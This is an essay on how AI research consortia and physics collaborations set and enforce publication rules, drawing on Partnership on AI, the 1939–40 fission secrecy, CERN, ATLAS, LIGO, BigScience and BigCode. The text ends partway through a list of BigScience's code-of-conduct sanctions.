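# How AI research consortia govern publication and enforce their rules

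## What an AI research consortium is and what its rules must settle

An AI research consortium is a group of parties that remain independent but do artificial intelligence research together under shared rules. The parties may be companies, universities, public institutes, individual researchers or states. They pool money, data, computing power or staff, and may produce a trained model, a benchmark or findings about safety. The consortium agreement is the contract or charter that sets the members' rights and duties towards each other.

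A single laboratory is easier to govern than a consortium because it has one management, and a director who tells a team to hold back a paper can rely on employment contracts. The members of a consortium employ their own people and answer to their own boards, funders or governments, so the group has only the authority that its agreement gives it. In a joint venture, two or more firms set up a business, usually a company in which they all hold shares, and that company can own the results and give orders to its staff. A trade association represents an industry's firms to governments and the public, and research is at most a secondary activity. These categories overlap in practice, since some consortia create a company or foundation to hold their money and some trade associations run research projects. The main question for publication rules is whether separate organisations hold results in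 common and have made promises to each other about them.

### The four questions

Suppose a university, a company and a public institute agree to jointly train a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. Their agreement must set out who makes decisions, what members may publish and when, whether members may do independent work, and what happens if a member breaks it.

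The voting rule determines whether one member can block a paper. If every decision requires all three votes, the company can block a paper that makes the model look bad. If two votes are enough, the university and the institute can publish something the company regards as a trade secret or dangerous. The members could leave such decisions to a committee or to outsiders, but they would then have to agree on whom to appoint.

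A consortium must also decide what to publish, and it may need several decisions because the outputs of a machine-learning project can be released separately. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose partners include large AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, distinguishes the research insights, the data, the trained model, the code, and an interface through which outsiders can use the model without having a copy. If an agreement mentions only "results", members may disagree about which of these it covers.

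Independent work is research that a member does outside the consortium on a matter its rules cover. The university in the example might do such work because its doctoral students need thesis topics, and the company might because it probably has models of its own. Independent work is unauthorised only if the rules forbid it or require consent that the member did not get.

The agreement should also settle who establishes the facts of an alleged breach, who chooses the penalty, and whether the accused member votes on it. Members follow rules partly to avoid penalties, but also because of what they would lose by leaving.

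### The basic instruments

Prior notice is a duty to show the other members a planned publication a fixed time before it appears. With a 30-day period, the university circulates its draft on 1 March and may publish on 31 March, unless someone raises an objection that the agreement recognises. In internal review, other members check the result itself before it leaves the consortium. For instance, the institute might rerun the university's tests of the model. This differs from a journal's peer review, which outsiders carry out. An embargo is a fixed period during which nobody may make a result public. The company might ask for six months to file a patent or to repair a weakness that the paper describes.

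Authorship rights determine who is listed as an author on a paper and who may decline to be. The three members could agree to list everyone who prepared the training data, and to let an engineer who rejects the conclusions remove her name.

Confidentiality is a duty not to pass on what a member learns from the others, so the institute's staff may see the company's data but may not describe it to anyone outside. Conferences impose the same duty on reviewers. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, forbids reviewers to share anything about a submission, including with unapproved language models. Reviewers also may not use a submission's ideas or code in their own work until the material is public and the author has given the appropriate permission.

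A licence sets out what other people may do with the owner's material. The consortium could allow anyone to use its model for research but forbid selling it. Partnership on AI suggests terms that include a ban on passing the material to third parties without permission and a duty to consult the original team before any wider release. It concedes that such terms are hard to enforce and may not deter a malicious user. Tiered access gives groups different levels of access according to risk and trust. For example, everyone may read the paper, registered researchers may send the model questions, and only the three members hold its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

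An exclusivity clause bars members from doing a certain kind of work outside the consortium. For example, it might prohibit each of the three from training a similar language model by itself for three years. It is the most intrusive of these instruments because it restricts work that a member pays for and carries out on its own premises.

Suspension takes away a member's rights for a time. A company that announces a result prematurely might lose its vote and its access to the shared data until it withdraws the announcement. Expulsion ends the membership, and the rule needs careful drafting because releasing the former member from confidentiality and exclusivity may benefit a member that wanted to act independently. Many small breaches deserve neither penalty. Graduated sanctions start small and become more severe when a breach is more serious or repeated. For example, a member might be warned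 for a first late notice, suspended for a second, and expelled for a deliberate leak.

### Banning the paper and banning the work

Prior notice, internal review and embargoes act on publication. An exclusivity clause acts on the research. Rules of both kinds can appear in one agreement, but they do different things, and biology offers an example of each. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how avian flu could spread among mammals. The experiments were over, and redaction would only have limited who could read the details. In 2019 scientists called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, after the announcement the year before that the first gene-edited babies had been born in China. They wanted the work itself to stop. (The physicists who held back results on nuclear fission in 1939–40 chose the narrower course and went on experimenting.)

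A member that is banned from publishing a result can still build on it or sell it, and someone could still steal it. A ban on the research itself prevents this if members obey it, but violations are harder to detect than a banned paper, which anyone can see, because an experiment on a member's own computers may leave no trace outside the building.

Control over papers also seems to have a weak effect on the research behind them, judging by what happens at AI conferences. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns such as privacy or harmful applications. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. They looked for later public versions of the 1,857 flagged submissions that were rejected or withdrawn, and compared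 versions in the 446 cases where they were confident of a match. In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing that bore on the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they framed or discussed it. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifiers from data or adding a safety evaluation.

Judging by the review histories, this may be because authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One author told the researchers that peer review was "really about an editorial process".

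The comparison cannot show why authors made their changes, and it leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. Only three of the 25 invited authors gave interviews. A conference also has less control over authors than a consortium has over its members. Authors can take a rejected paper to another venue, where new reviewers may never hear of the concern, but a member remains bound by its duties under a consortium agreement. The point about timing applies better to consortia. By the time reviewers see a full manuscript, the researchers have usually chosen their problem, collected their data and run most of their experiments. A consortium that first hears of a member's project through a 30-day notice is in the same position.

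### Why publication is contested in AI

The case for openness is strong, and Partnership on AI sets out most of it. Outsiders who can read a paper and repeat its experiments find errors that the original team missed. Openness also lets researchers build on each other's work, and the public benefits from technology that might otherwise serve only its owner. When research describes a danger, publishing it lets other people study that danger and work on defences. Scientific careers also depend on credit, and a researcher who holds back a discovery may see somebody else publish it first.

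However, publication is irreversible. Once a laboratory posts a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. A published method can't be withdrawn either, because readers have already learned it. With an interface, the owner keeps the model on its own servers and can restrict or cut off its use. A group that is unsure about a model can therefore open an interface first and release the weights later, but once it has released the weights, it can no longer limit people to the interface.

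The established practice in computer security is that someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker before the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. Partnership on AI points out that this often doesn't work for AI, because there may be no maker to tell. If a team finds a way to produce realistic fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can fix. The team could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and vetting them takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

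A team that wants neither full release nor silence can delay publication in several ways. It can release weaker versions first and watch what people do with them, or announce a release date in advance. It can also wait for an event, such as news that another group is about to publish similar work. Partnership on AI's aim is to make misuse harder and gain time; it does not claim that these delays prevent misuse permanently. To protect credit in the meantime, it suggests that authors publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from the file. The hash reveals none of the content, but authors can use it later to prove that they had written the paper by the date they published the hash.

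A delay by one organisation may achieve little, however, because a competitor can use the time to launch a similar system without the safeguards that the first was waiting for. This is a reason to make such rules jointly, through a consortium. A company may also call its secrecy responsible when it only wants to protect its property. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive is real, because the company withholds the evidence they would need. Fellow consortium members with a right of internal review can judge this better, provided that they are not all after the same commercial advantage.

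### The Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published in May 2021, is the best-known early attempt to write publication norms for the whole field. It was prompted by two earlier experiments: OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and NeurIPS's decision to require a statement of "broader impact" with every paper in 2020. The paper followed two years of meetings with researchers and others, and made six recommendations to three groups.

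Individual researchers were to report more in their papers and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work. They should state the size of their contribution and what motivated it. They should also discuss possible harms, at a length proportionate to the advance, and concentrate on what their own work newly made possible, because otherwise every paper on facial recognition could repeat the same paragraph about surveillance. Finally, they should report how much computation they used, partly because this indicates how much someone else would need to train a similar model.

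Partnership on AI advised the heads of laboratories and research groups to consider consequences early, while a team could still change its plans, and to commend people who pointed out risks. For conferences and journals, it recommended that ordinary reviewers judge how seriously authors had engaged with the consequences of their work. A separate panel with wider expertise should decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in full, and could propose redactions, a staged release or sharing code only with vetted users. Partnership on AI wanted the two judgements kept separate because authors would stop listing risks honestly if doing so could get their paper rejected.

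The recommendations were not binding. The organisation described the paper as a basis for discussion and attached no penalties to it, although a venue that followed the last recommendation might withhold a paper. It acknowledged drawbacks, including extra work for overstretched reviewers, a false sense of security, and the chance that malicious readers would use a published list of misuses as a guide. It held that the responsible course for most research was to publish as widely as possible.

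Uptake was uneven. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up led by Partnership on AI staff, notes that the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* cited the white paper when it began to ask for ethical statements in research that identifies people. But most conferences and journals still had no ethics review, including the leading ones in computer vision, a subfield much closer to surveillance than the theory and methods NeurIPS is known for. The follow-up also cites a survey on the 2020 NeurIPS requirement, in which most respondents had spent less than two hours on their impact statements.

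The organisation has since moved on to other subjects. In 2023 it issued guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build products. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) extended it to the firms that adapt and host these models. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) describes work on synthetic media, workers and public policy, among other subjects, but no project on research publication.

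Some of what the white paper asked for exists anyway, but it is hard to say how much its recommendations contributed, because NeurIPS had started its own ethics review in 2020, before the paper came out. The conference now has a second round of review by ethics specialists. It also has penalties, which the 2021 paper lacked. Its code of ethics allows it to revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences. In practice, the ethics reviewers mostly advise. NeurIPS (2026), in its call for ethics reviewers, describes their work as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The main programme committee decides on acceptance and may, in rare cases, reject a paper for a gross violation. According to Nishi and colleagues, the conference accepted several papers conditionally in the 2021 cycle and rejected one on ethical grounds.

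## Publication rules among physicists: the fission secrecy of 1939–40, CERN and LIGO

In 1939, nuclear physicists tried to agree to withhold dangerous results, with no contract, common budget or penalties. The attempt collapsed within weeks, but a second one in 1940 worked inside the United States. After the war, physicists formed much larger groups around machines that no single university could afford, such as the particle collider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and LIGO, a pair of American detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. These groups wrote detailed publication rules.

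### Szilard's appeal in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, when he realised that a chain reaction might be possible. If one neutron could make a nucleus emit two more, those two could set off others, and the release of energy would grow very fast. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Drawing on private papers and interviews, the historian Spencer Weart found that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from his patent, and regarded secrecy as alien to science (*Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

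In January 1939 news reached New York that researchers in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered remote, while Szilard wanted to assume that it was real and take precautions.

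On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, known as Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was one of the few that could measure the neutrons. He explained the danger but made only a weak request for secrecy, saying only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not raise secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

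The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept the majority's view, and asked the journal to delay publication. When he saw the French paper, he concluded that there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction could work. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who was slow to make it.

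Meanwhile Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a more definite plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Today this would be called an embargo with tiered access. The date on which a journal received a paper would show who was first, as would the cryptographic hash that Partnership on AI later suggested.

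Many people agreed to the plan to withhold fission papers. In Britain, the physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed anyway. A team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The organisers also brought in John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

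### Why Paris published

Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard cabled back that the report concerned a harmless side effect, neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, and that the Carnegie group had since promised to cooperate. The French answered that Joliot favored publishing now.

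The news report was only one of their reasons. As Weart tells it, Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly when, as far as they knew, its promoters were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more credible. If somebody else published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. Even if every laboratory complied, they did not believe that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

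Smyth gives a different explanation in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project. He writes that Joliot apparently refused because *Physical Review* had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's version has better support because he quotes the cables, which name the news service.

Pegram decided secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and official research programmes followed.

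Weart judges that the plan had come "within an inch of success". Only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them could have kept the number out of print for a time. How long is harder to say, because other laboratories knew that the question was important and the February news report had already mentioned an explosive chain reaction.

### The Breit committee of 1940

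After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing papers on it. The US government had set up a uranium committee, which did almost nothing about secrecy. When Szilard raised the matter in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

By then Szilard had started withholding papers one at a time. He held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to delay a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Pegram eventually asked him to do the same. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption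 wrongly and turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks the American figure could have led them to a different approach, although nobody can know what they would have done with it.

This approach relied on authors to see why their results were sensitive. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay publication. But in June *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted and had not connected their work with the fission problem. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

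Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more systematic method. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and argued there for censorship. The Council appointed a committee on publications and made Breit chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, but Weart places it around the start of June. In an interview, *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit recalled a publications committee under Frank Jewett.

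Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee circulated each paper by post for comment. It cleared the innocuous papers and withheld the others, which only a limited number of researchers could read. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Editors and leading scientists agreed, some of them reluctantly. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government participation.

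The scheme had drawbacks. Szilard had already pointed out that not publishing hurt little-known physicists more than established ones, and had suggested a special fund to supplement the former's salaries. Soviet physicists also inferred that the United States had a secret programme when well-known names disappeared from the journals. The censorship, still voluntary, later widened to all American scientific publications. TIME reported during the war that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open.

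### What changed between the two attempts

The 1939 plan depended on promises from every important laboratory, so a refusal in Paris was enough to end it. In 1940 the journals controlled publication. Authors who disliked secrecy still needed an editor to print their papers, and the editors had agreed to ask Breit first. His committee could also recognise a danger that authors had overlooked, as McMillan and Abelson had overlooked the danger in their paper. The committee wrote with the authority of the National Academy, whereas Szilard in 1939 had no job and no official position.

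The cable to Halban had also offered to protect credit, and neither scheme had formal penalties. The largest difference may have been the war. By June 1940 the French army was in retreat, and the European laboratories most likely to publish first had already stopped. Breit did not have to persuade Joliot, so his success does not prove that such a committee could have maintained an agreement among rival laboratories in several countries in peacetime.

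### CERN's duty to publish

Kowarski, one of the three who had signed the reply from Paris, later wrote *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, which traces the laboratory to two aims that came together after the war. Scientists wanted access to large equipment, and statesmen wanted fields in which European countries could work together.

The founding treaty settled the question of secrecy at the outset. Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation may have no concern with military work, and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The article sets no deadline, and it does not specify whether "results" includes raw data. CERN can therefore allow its researchers months of private checking without breaking the treaty. (Later plans for a "CERN for AI" differ on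 how much of this openness to copy.)

The duty applies to the organisation's own results. Article III requires member states to make the exchange of scientific information easier, but a state may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its security interests. The Convention does not prevent members from doing similar research at home, and CERN must try to avoid duplicating their laboratories' existing work.

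The treaty provides few sanctions. A state loses its vote in the governing Council if it owes more than its contributions for the current year and the previous one, unless two-thirds of all members excuse it because the cause is beyond its control. The Council can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations. If states disagree about the meaning of the treaty and the Council cannot settle the dispute, they must take it to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another method.

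### How a result leaves ATLAS

CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide, but separate collaborations of universities and institutes build and operate the detectors. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, look for many of the same particles, and each keeps its analyses secret from the other until they are ready.

Suppose a few ATLAS physicists are searching for a particle that decays into two photons. They select the relevant collisions, estimate how many would occur without the new particle, and describe the work in an internal note. The group responsible for that area of physics discusses the analysis. An editorial board of ATLAS members who did not carry it out then examines the note and the draft paper, and can ask for further checks. After the analysis passes this stage, the draft goes to the entire collaboration. Any member may comment, and the analysts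 must respond before the collaboration's leaders approve the final version.

A publications committee oversees the process. An older page, the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS Authorship Committee*, describes a committee of 12 members appointed for two-year terms by the board representing the member institutes. CERN's experimental physics department can approve a paper, ask for more refereeing, or hold it while consulting the collaboration's management, but CERN does not normally expect to referee papers again if a large collaboration has reviewed them thoroughly. If the department does not answer in time, the authors may go ahead, so an inattentive reviewer cannot block a paper indefinitely. The preprint then becomes public and the journal begins its own peer review. The published paper is free to read, under an open-access commitment that ATLAS's board approved in 2007 and that the ATLAS Collaboration's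 *ATLAS Policy Documents* still list.

The paper lists all qualified members in alphabetical order, thousands of them, including people who built or maintained the detector and took no part in the analysis. This rewards work that the data depend on, but it makes an individual's contribution hard to see. In answers to a questionnaire, the ATLAS Collaboration acknowledged a need to explain to colleagues in other fields what a place on such a list means. It also cited a survey in which its members were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elected posts, but not always with that of posts such as analysis contact, where individuals choose the appointee at their own discretion. The author list does not single anyone out, so these appointments affect who becomes known for a result.

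### The 2011 leak

In April 2011, someone anonymously posted the abstract of an internal ATLAS note in the comments of a physics blog. The note's four authors claimed to have found a particle with a mass of about 115 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) that decayed into two photons. They interpreted it as a possible Higgs boson, the particle the collider's physicists most wanted to find. They gave the signal a significance of four standard deviations, but physicists usually require five for a discovery. The signal was about thirty times as strong as the standard theory predicted for a Higgs, so they also presented it as evidence of new physics.

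The note was at the start of the process described above, and the collaboration had not reviewed it. Many colleagues first heard of it from the press. ATLAS and CERN responded that such signals often appear during analysis and disappear on closer examination, and that people should take seriously only results the collaboration had approved. A few weeks later ATLAS released its own two-photon search, with roughly twice as much data, and found no excess at 115 GeV. In July 2012 ATLAS and CMS each announced a new particle at about 125 GeV, which turned out to be the Higgs boson.

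The leak therefore bypassed a review that would have stopped a false claim. ATLAS could have reduced the risk by restricting who saw early notes, but then fewer people could have found the mistake. Open discussion inside a consortium depends on members keeping what they read confidential, and this case also shows how hard that is to enforce. Someone posted the abstract anonymously, so ATLAS would have had to identify the leaker before it could penalise anyone.

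### LIGO's rules on data and separate papers

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration has published more of its rules. Its member groups sign agreements setting out what each will contribute, and a panel reviews their work every year. In return, the bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) give all members free and equal access to detector data, provided they obey the rules on its use, distribution and publication. Members must also share their own LIGO research with each other and keep unpublished results confidential. They earn authorship of collaboration papers through work. The main conditions are a waiting period after joining, at least half of one's research effort, and the equivalent of about seven hours a week.

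The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's policies (2023) require every full-collaboration paper to circulate among members three times, for at least a week each time. The first draft may be incomplete, because its purpose is to let members comment on the scope and any overlap with other papers. The second contains complete results and accompanies or follows a presentation to the whole collaboration. Before the third circulation, reviewers must confirm that the results are valid, an editorial board must approve the paper's presentation, and the management team must agree to its release. Members then have a final week to report serious errors and to add or remove their names. When a paper announces a discovery, LIGO should also release the relevant data, such as about an hour of data around a brief signal.

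LIGO members may write papers of their own, but normally not with data that LIGO has not yet released. There are exceptions for technical subjects such as calibration, but a paper with new observational results needs the unanimous support of the relevant scientific chairs before the collaboration's spokesperson can approve it. Members may publish papers based on public data unless these would pre-empt a planned collaboration paper. The editorial board compares the scientific goals, methods and data of the two papers, and if they overlap too much, the member's paper has to wait.

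This can affect work with other organisations. In May 2023 the leaders of the group that studies merging black holes and neutron stars gave advice on measuring the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. They said no LIGO member should be an author of a measurement based on newly released data if it was published before the collaboration's own paper on those data. An astronomer who belongs to both LIGO and a telescope team might therefore have to take her name off the telescope team's paper, while colleagues outside LIGO could publish at once.

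According to LIGO's policies, members' separate papers cause some of the most contentious disputes. Members fear that outsiders, who can use the data freely after release, will publish before them. But LIGO wants to deter members from neglecting joint work to pursue private papers with inside knowledge, which it says discourages colleagues who are working to a deadline on the collaboration's paper. The group on mergers is stricter and by default requires members to start or repeat their separate analyses from the public files after release.

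LIGO does, however, exempt work that a group does outside the joint programme and that collaboration meetings have not significantly influenced. Members may publish conclusions that contradict an earlier LIGO paper, although LIGO may review how they describe its measurements. The reviewer has a strict limit of 14 days for these separate papers. Doctoral students can submit a thesis without full review if they include a disclaimer, but they may not announce a new detection from unreleased data before LIGO does.

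LIGO's members can usually join another experiment, too. They are barred only from a "competing collaboration", which must pursue at least one of LIGO's scientific goals. Its detectors, whether running or under construction, must be sensitive to some of the same frequencies as LIGO's or be able to add information about the sources LIGO observes. One side must also have explicitly decided not to cooperate, and LIGO's Council must approve the label.

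Delaying a paper is the mildest consequence in these rules. Access to data depends on obeying them, so a member who breaks them can also lose that access. If a group's agreement goes unsigned in two successive yearly reviews because of poor performance, the group loses its membership and its people immediately lose their authorship rights. The Council can expel a person or a whole group for wilful or egregious violations by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Members who leave voluntarily keep their authorship for a time, but expelled members do not. Nobody who leaves may keep using unpublished data or knowledge obtained through LIGO, and departing groups must leave their code and results behind.

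The 2023 policies gave the accused a right to submit a written statement, in a section that was still under development. Apart from the delay, neither text sets out graduated sanctions for breaking the publication rules, and neither is evidence that the Council has ever expelled anyone. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration has since revised its expulsion clause, and Freise, Tanner and colleagues issued a new edition of *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration* in September 2026.

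### What depends on the shared machine

LIGO can ask members to wait to publish because they have no detectors of their own. A member that left would lose early access to the data, and joining a rival would help only if the rival's instruments were similarly sensitive. *Essence of IGWN*, a draft proposal for a single governing structure in the field, explicitly offers groups early data in exchange for meeting common obligations. Affiliates with lighter duties get neither unreleased data nor authorship on papers that use them. Members keep their advantage only until the data are released. For their next long observing run, LIGO and its partners plan to publish data in 12-month blocks, each a year after the block ends, and an American funder has been pressing them to shorten the private period.

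The shared machine is also why the author lists include everyone, since an analyst cannot produce a result without the people who built the detector. It is also why ATLAS could correct the 2011 claim with authority. ATLAS held the additional data, and CMS was the only other experiment in a good position to test the signal independently.

Szilard had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. Joliot owned his neutron source, so exclusion from the pact would have denied him only the manuscripts of other laboratories. Breit could use a shared resource, the journals, to control papers but not experiments. A company in an AI consortium is closer to Joliot's position if it has enough computers and data to train a similar model itself. If it depends on the group's computing cluster or on data that only the group holds, that access can support rules like LIGO's.

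Other features don't require such dependence. Any consortium can circulate drafts early, set a deadline for reviewers, treat silence as consent, record the date of a withheld discovery, and let members remove their names.

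## BigScience and BigCode: open collaborations to train language models

LIGO can make its members wait to publish because they need its detectors. Language-model researchers need scarce computing clusters, but the trained model is a file that anyone can copy. BigScience, which began in 2021, and BigCode, which began in 2022, each brought together hundreds of researchers to train a language model, then released it publicly. Their organisers wrote rules about behaviour, licences and later use, but very few about what members could publish.

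### BigScience

BigScience grew out of conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and people at two French public computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. GENCI had built the Jean Zay supercomputer, which had close to 2,700 graphics processors (the chips used for training), and IDRIS ran it. The group decided to train a language model of the order of 100 billion weights. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), they chose that size because companies were training most such models privately, without oversight from other researchers.

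BigScience started in January 2021 as an application for computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Its organisers approached universities, national libraries and advocacy groups while the goals were still open. Akiki and colleagues describe no entry test. More than 1,200 people registered and gained access to the project's chat channels, but the organisers could trace contributions to the released material from only 365 of them.

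Members worked in groups on subjects such as training data, engineering, evaluation and law. The number of groups grew from ten to thirty because any participant could propose a new one. Each group had chairs, who held a joint call every two weeks. Everyone could read a group's working documents, but only its members could edit them. Groups decided by consensus, which meant that before going ahead they had to address the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise.

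Nobody had a formal casting vote. The supercomputer's schedule forced decisions, because it fixed the date by which the training data had to be ready. Groups therefore did work in parallel that they would have preferred to do in sequence. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without them. The organisers surveyed participants at the end. Only 24 replied, and most of their suggestions for next time included "a bit more steering".

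BigScience never became a legal entity. Setting one up would have taken too long, and an informal project was easier for company employees to join without approval from their managers. Without a legal entity, however, the project could not pay contributors or buy licences for data, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part. BigScience also had nothing like the binding contracts of publicly funded consortia, so it had no consortium agreement to enforce against a member who broke a promise.

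Some people joined hoping to become co-authors, and the workshop led to at least 16 papers besides its dataset and its model, BLOOM. But Akiki and colleagues give no rule for who qualified as an author, whereas LIGO specifies a waiting period and a minimum number of hours.

### BigCode

BigCode set out to train a model that writes computer programs. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, had admired BigScience and suggested a joint project to Wolf. ServiceNow and Hugging Face signed a research collaboration agreement, then invited others to join in September 2022. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) summarises the agreement's scope but does not reproduce the agreement, so the companies may have made promises to each other that the volunteers never saw.

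Applicants to BigCode needed a professional research background and time to spare, and the organisers generally expected them to belong to a university or a company's research staff. Everyone had to follow a code of conduct and understand the rules on intellectual property. By 4 May 2023 the project had 675 participants, 629 of them from the research community, in 62 countries.

The two companies kept more control than Hugging Face had formally held in BigScience. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led a steering committee, supported by a core team that initially came entirely from the two companies. BigCode's *Organization* also directed members to settle disagreements among themselves if they could. If they couldn't, the head of the working group led a discussion, and the steering committee broke a tie as a last resort. Anyone who wanted to lead a new working group needed the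 committee's approval.

The committee was also responsible for "research strategy and publication goals". The governance card does not specify whether this meant only choosing which papers the project would write or also included a right to delay a member's own paper. It mentions no duty to give prior notice, no embargo, no exclusivity clause, and no dispute that reached the committee.

ServiceNow supplied the cluster used to train SantaCoder, a small first model, and Hugging Face supplied the 512-processor cluster used to train StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion weights. The companies also contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees in staff time. Hughes and colleagues had no precise record of the time volunteers contributed, but estimate that it was at least as much.

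BigCode set its release terms before most of the work began. Its *How we manage IP* required contributors to supply code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets others use, change and sell the code, and the project released its own code on the same terms. Papers and other documents carried a licence that requires users to credit the source. BigCode announced in its membership form that models would come with a responsible-AI licence. If a contributor wanted stricter terms for some code, the organisers' general policy was to put it in a repository outside BigCode's own.

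BigCode restricted access to some of its data more than others. Anyone who accepted the terms of use could download The Stack, its 6.4-terabyte collection of program code, but only the project's stewards could see the 102 terabytes from which they had filtered it. A smaller dataset, in which paid workers had marked names, passwords and other private information, went only to researchers whom the maintainers approved. Programmers could also ask BigCode to remove their code, and 44 had done so by the time it prepared StarCoder's training data. People who downloaded The Stack had to agree to replace their copies with newer versions, so that removed code would disappear from those too. People had downloaded it about 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode had no obvious way to check what happened to the copies.

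Neither the governance card nor the account of BigScience covers authorship. The card refers readers to the published papers for the list of contributors, and it records that Hugging Face sent T-shirts to the people named on one of those papers.

### The charter and the codes of conduct

BigScience's ethical charter sets out values including openness, inclusivity and responsibility. Members drafted it together and approved the final version through a questionnaire. The charter makes contributors accountable for compliance, individually and as a group, but it specifies no penalty for breaches and appoints no one to judge them. Anyone who disagrees with a value has a right to object "at appropriate times and places".

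Penalties appear instead in BigScience's *Code of Conduct*, which adapts a text that many open-source projects use. It sets out graduated sanctions in four steps:

- For unprofessional language or behaviour, the project's leaders send a private written warning and may ask for a public apology.
- For a more serious incident or a series of them, they issue a warning with consequences, and the person must avoid everyone involved for a set time.
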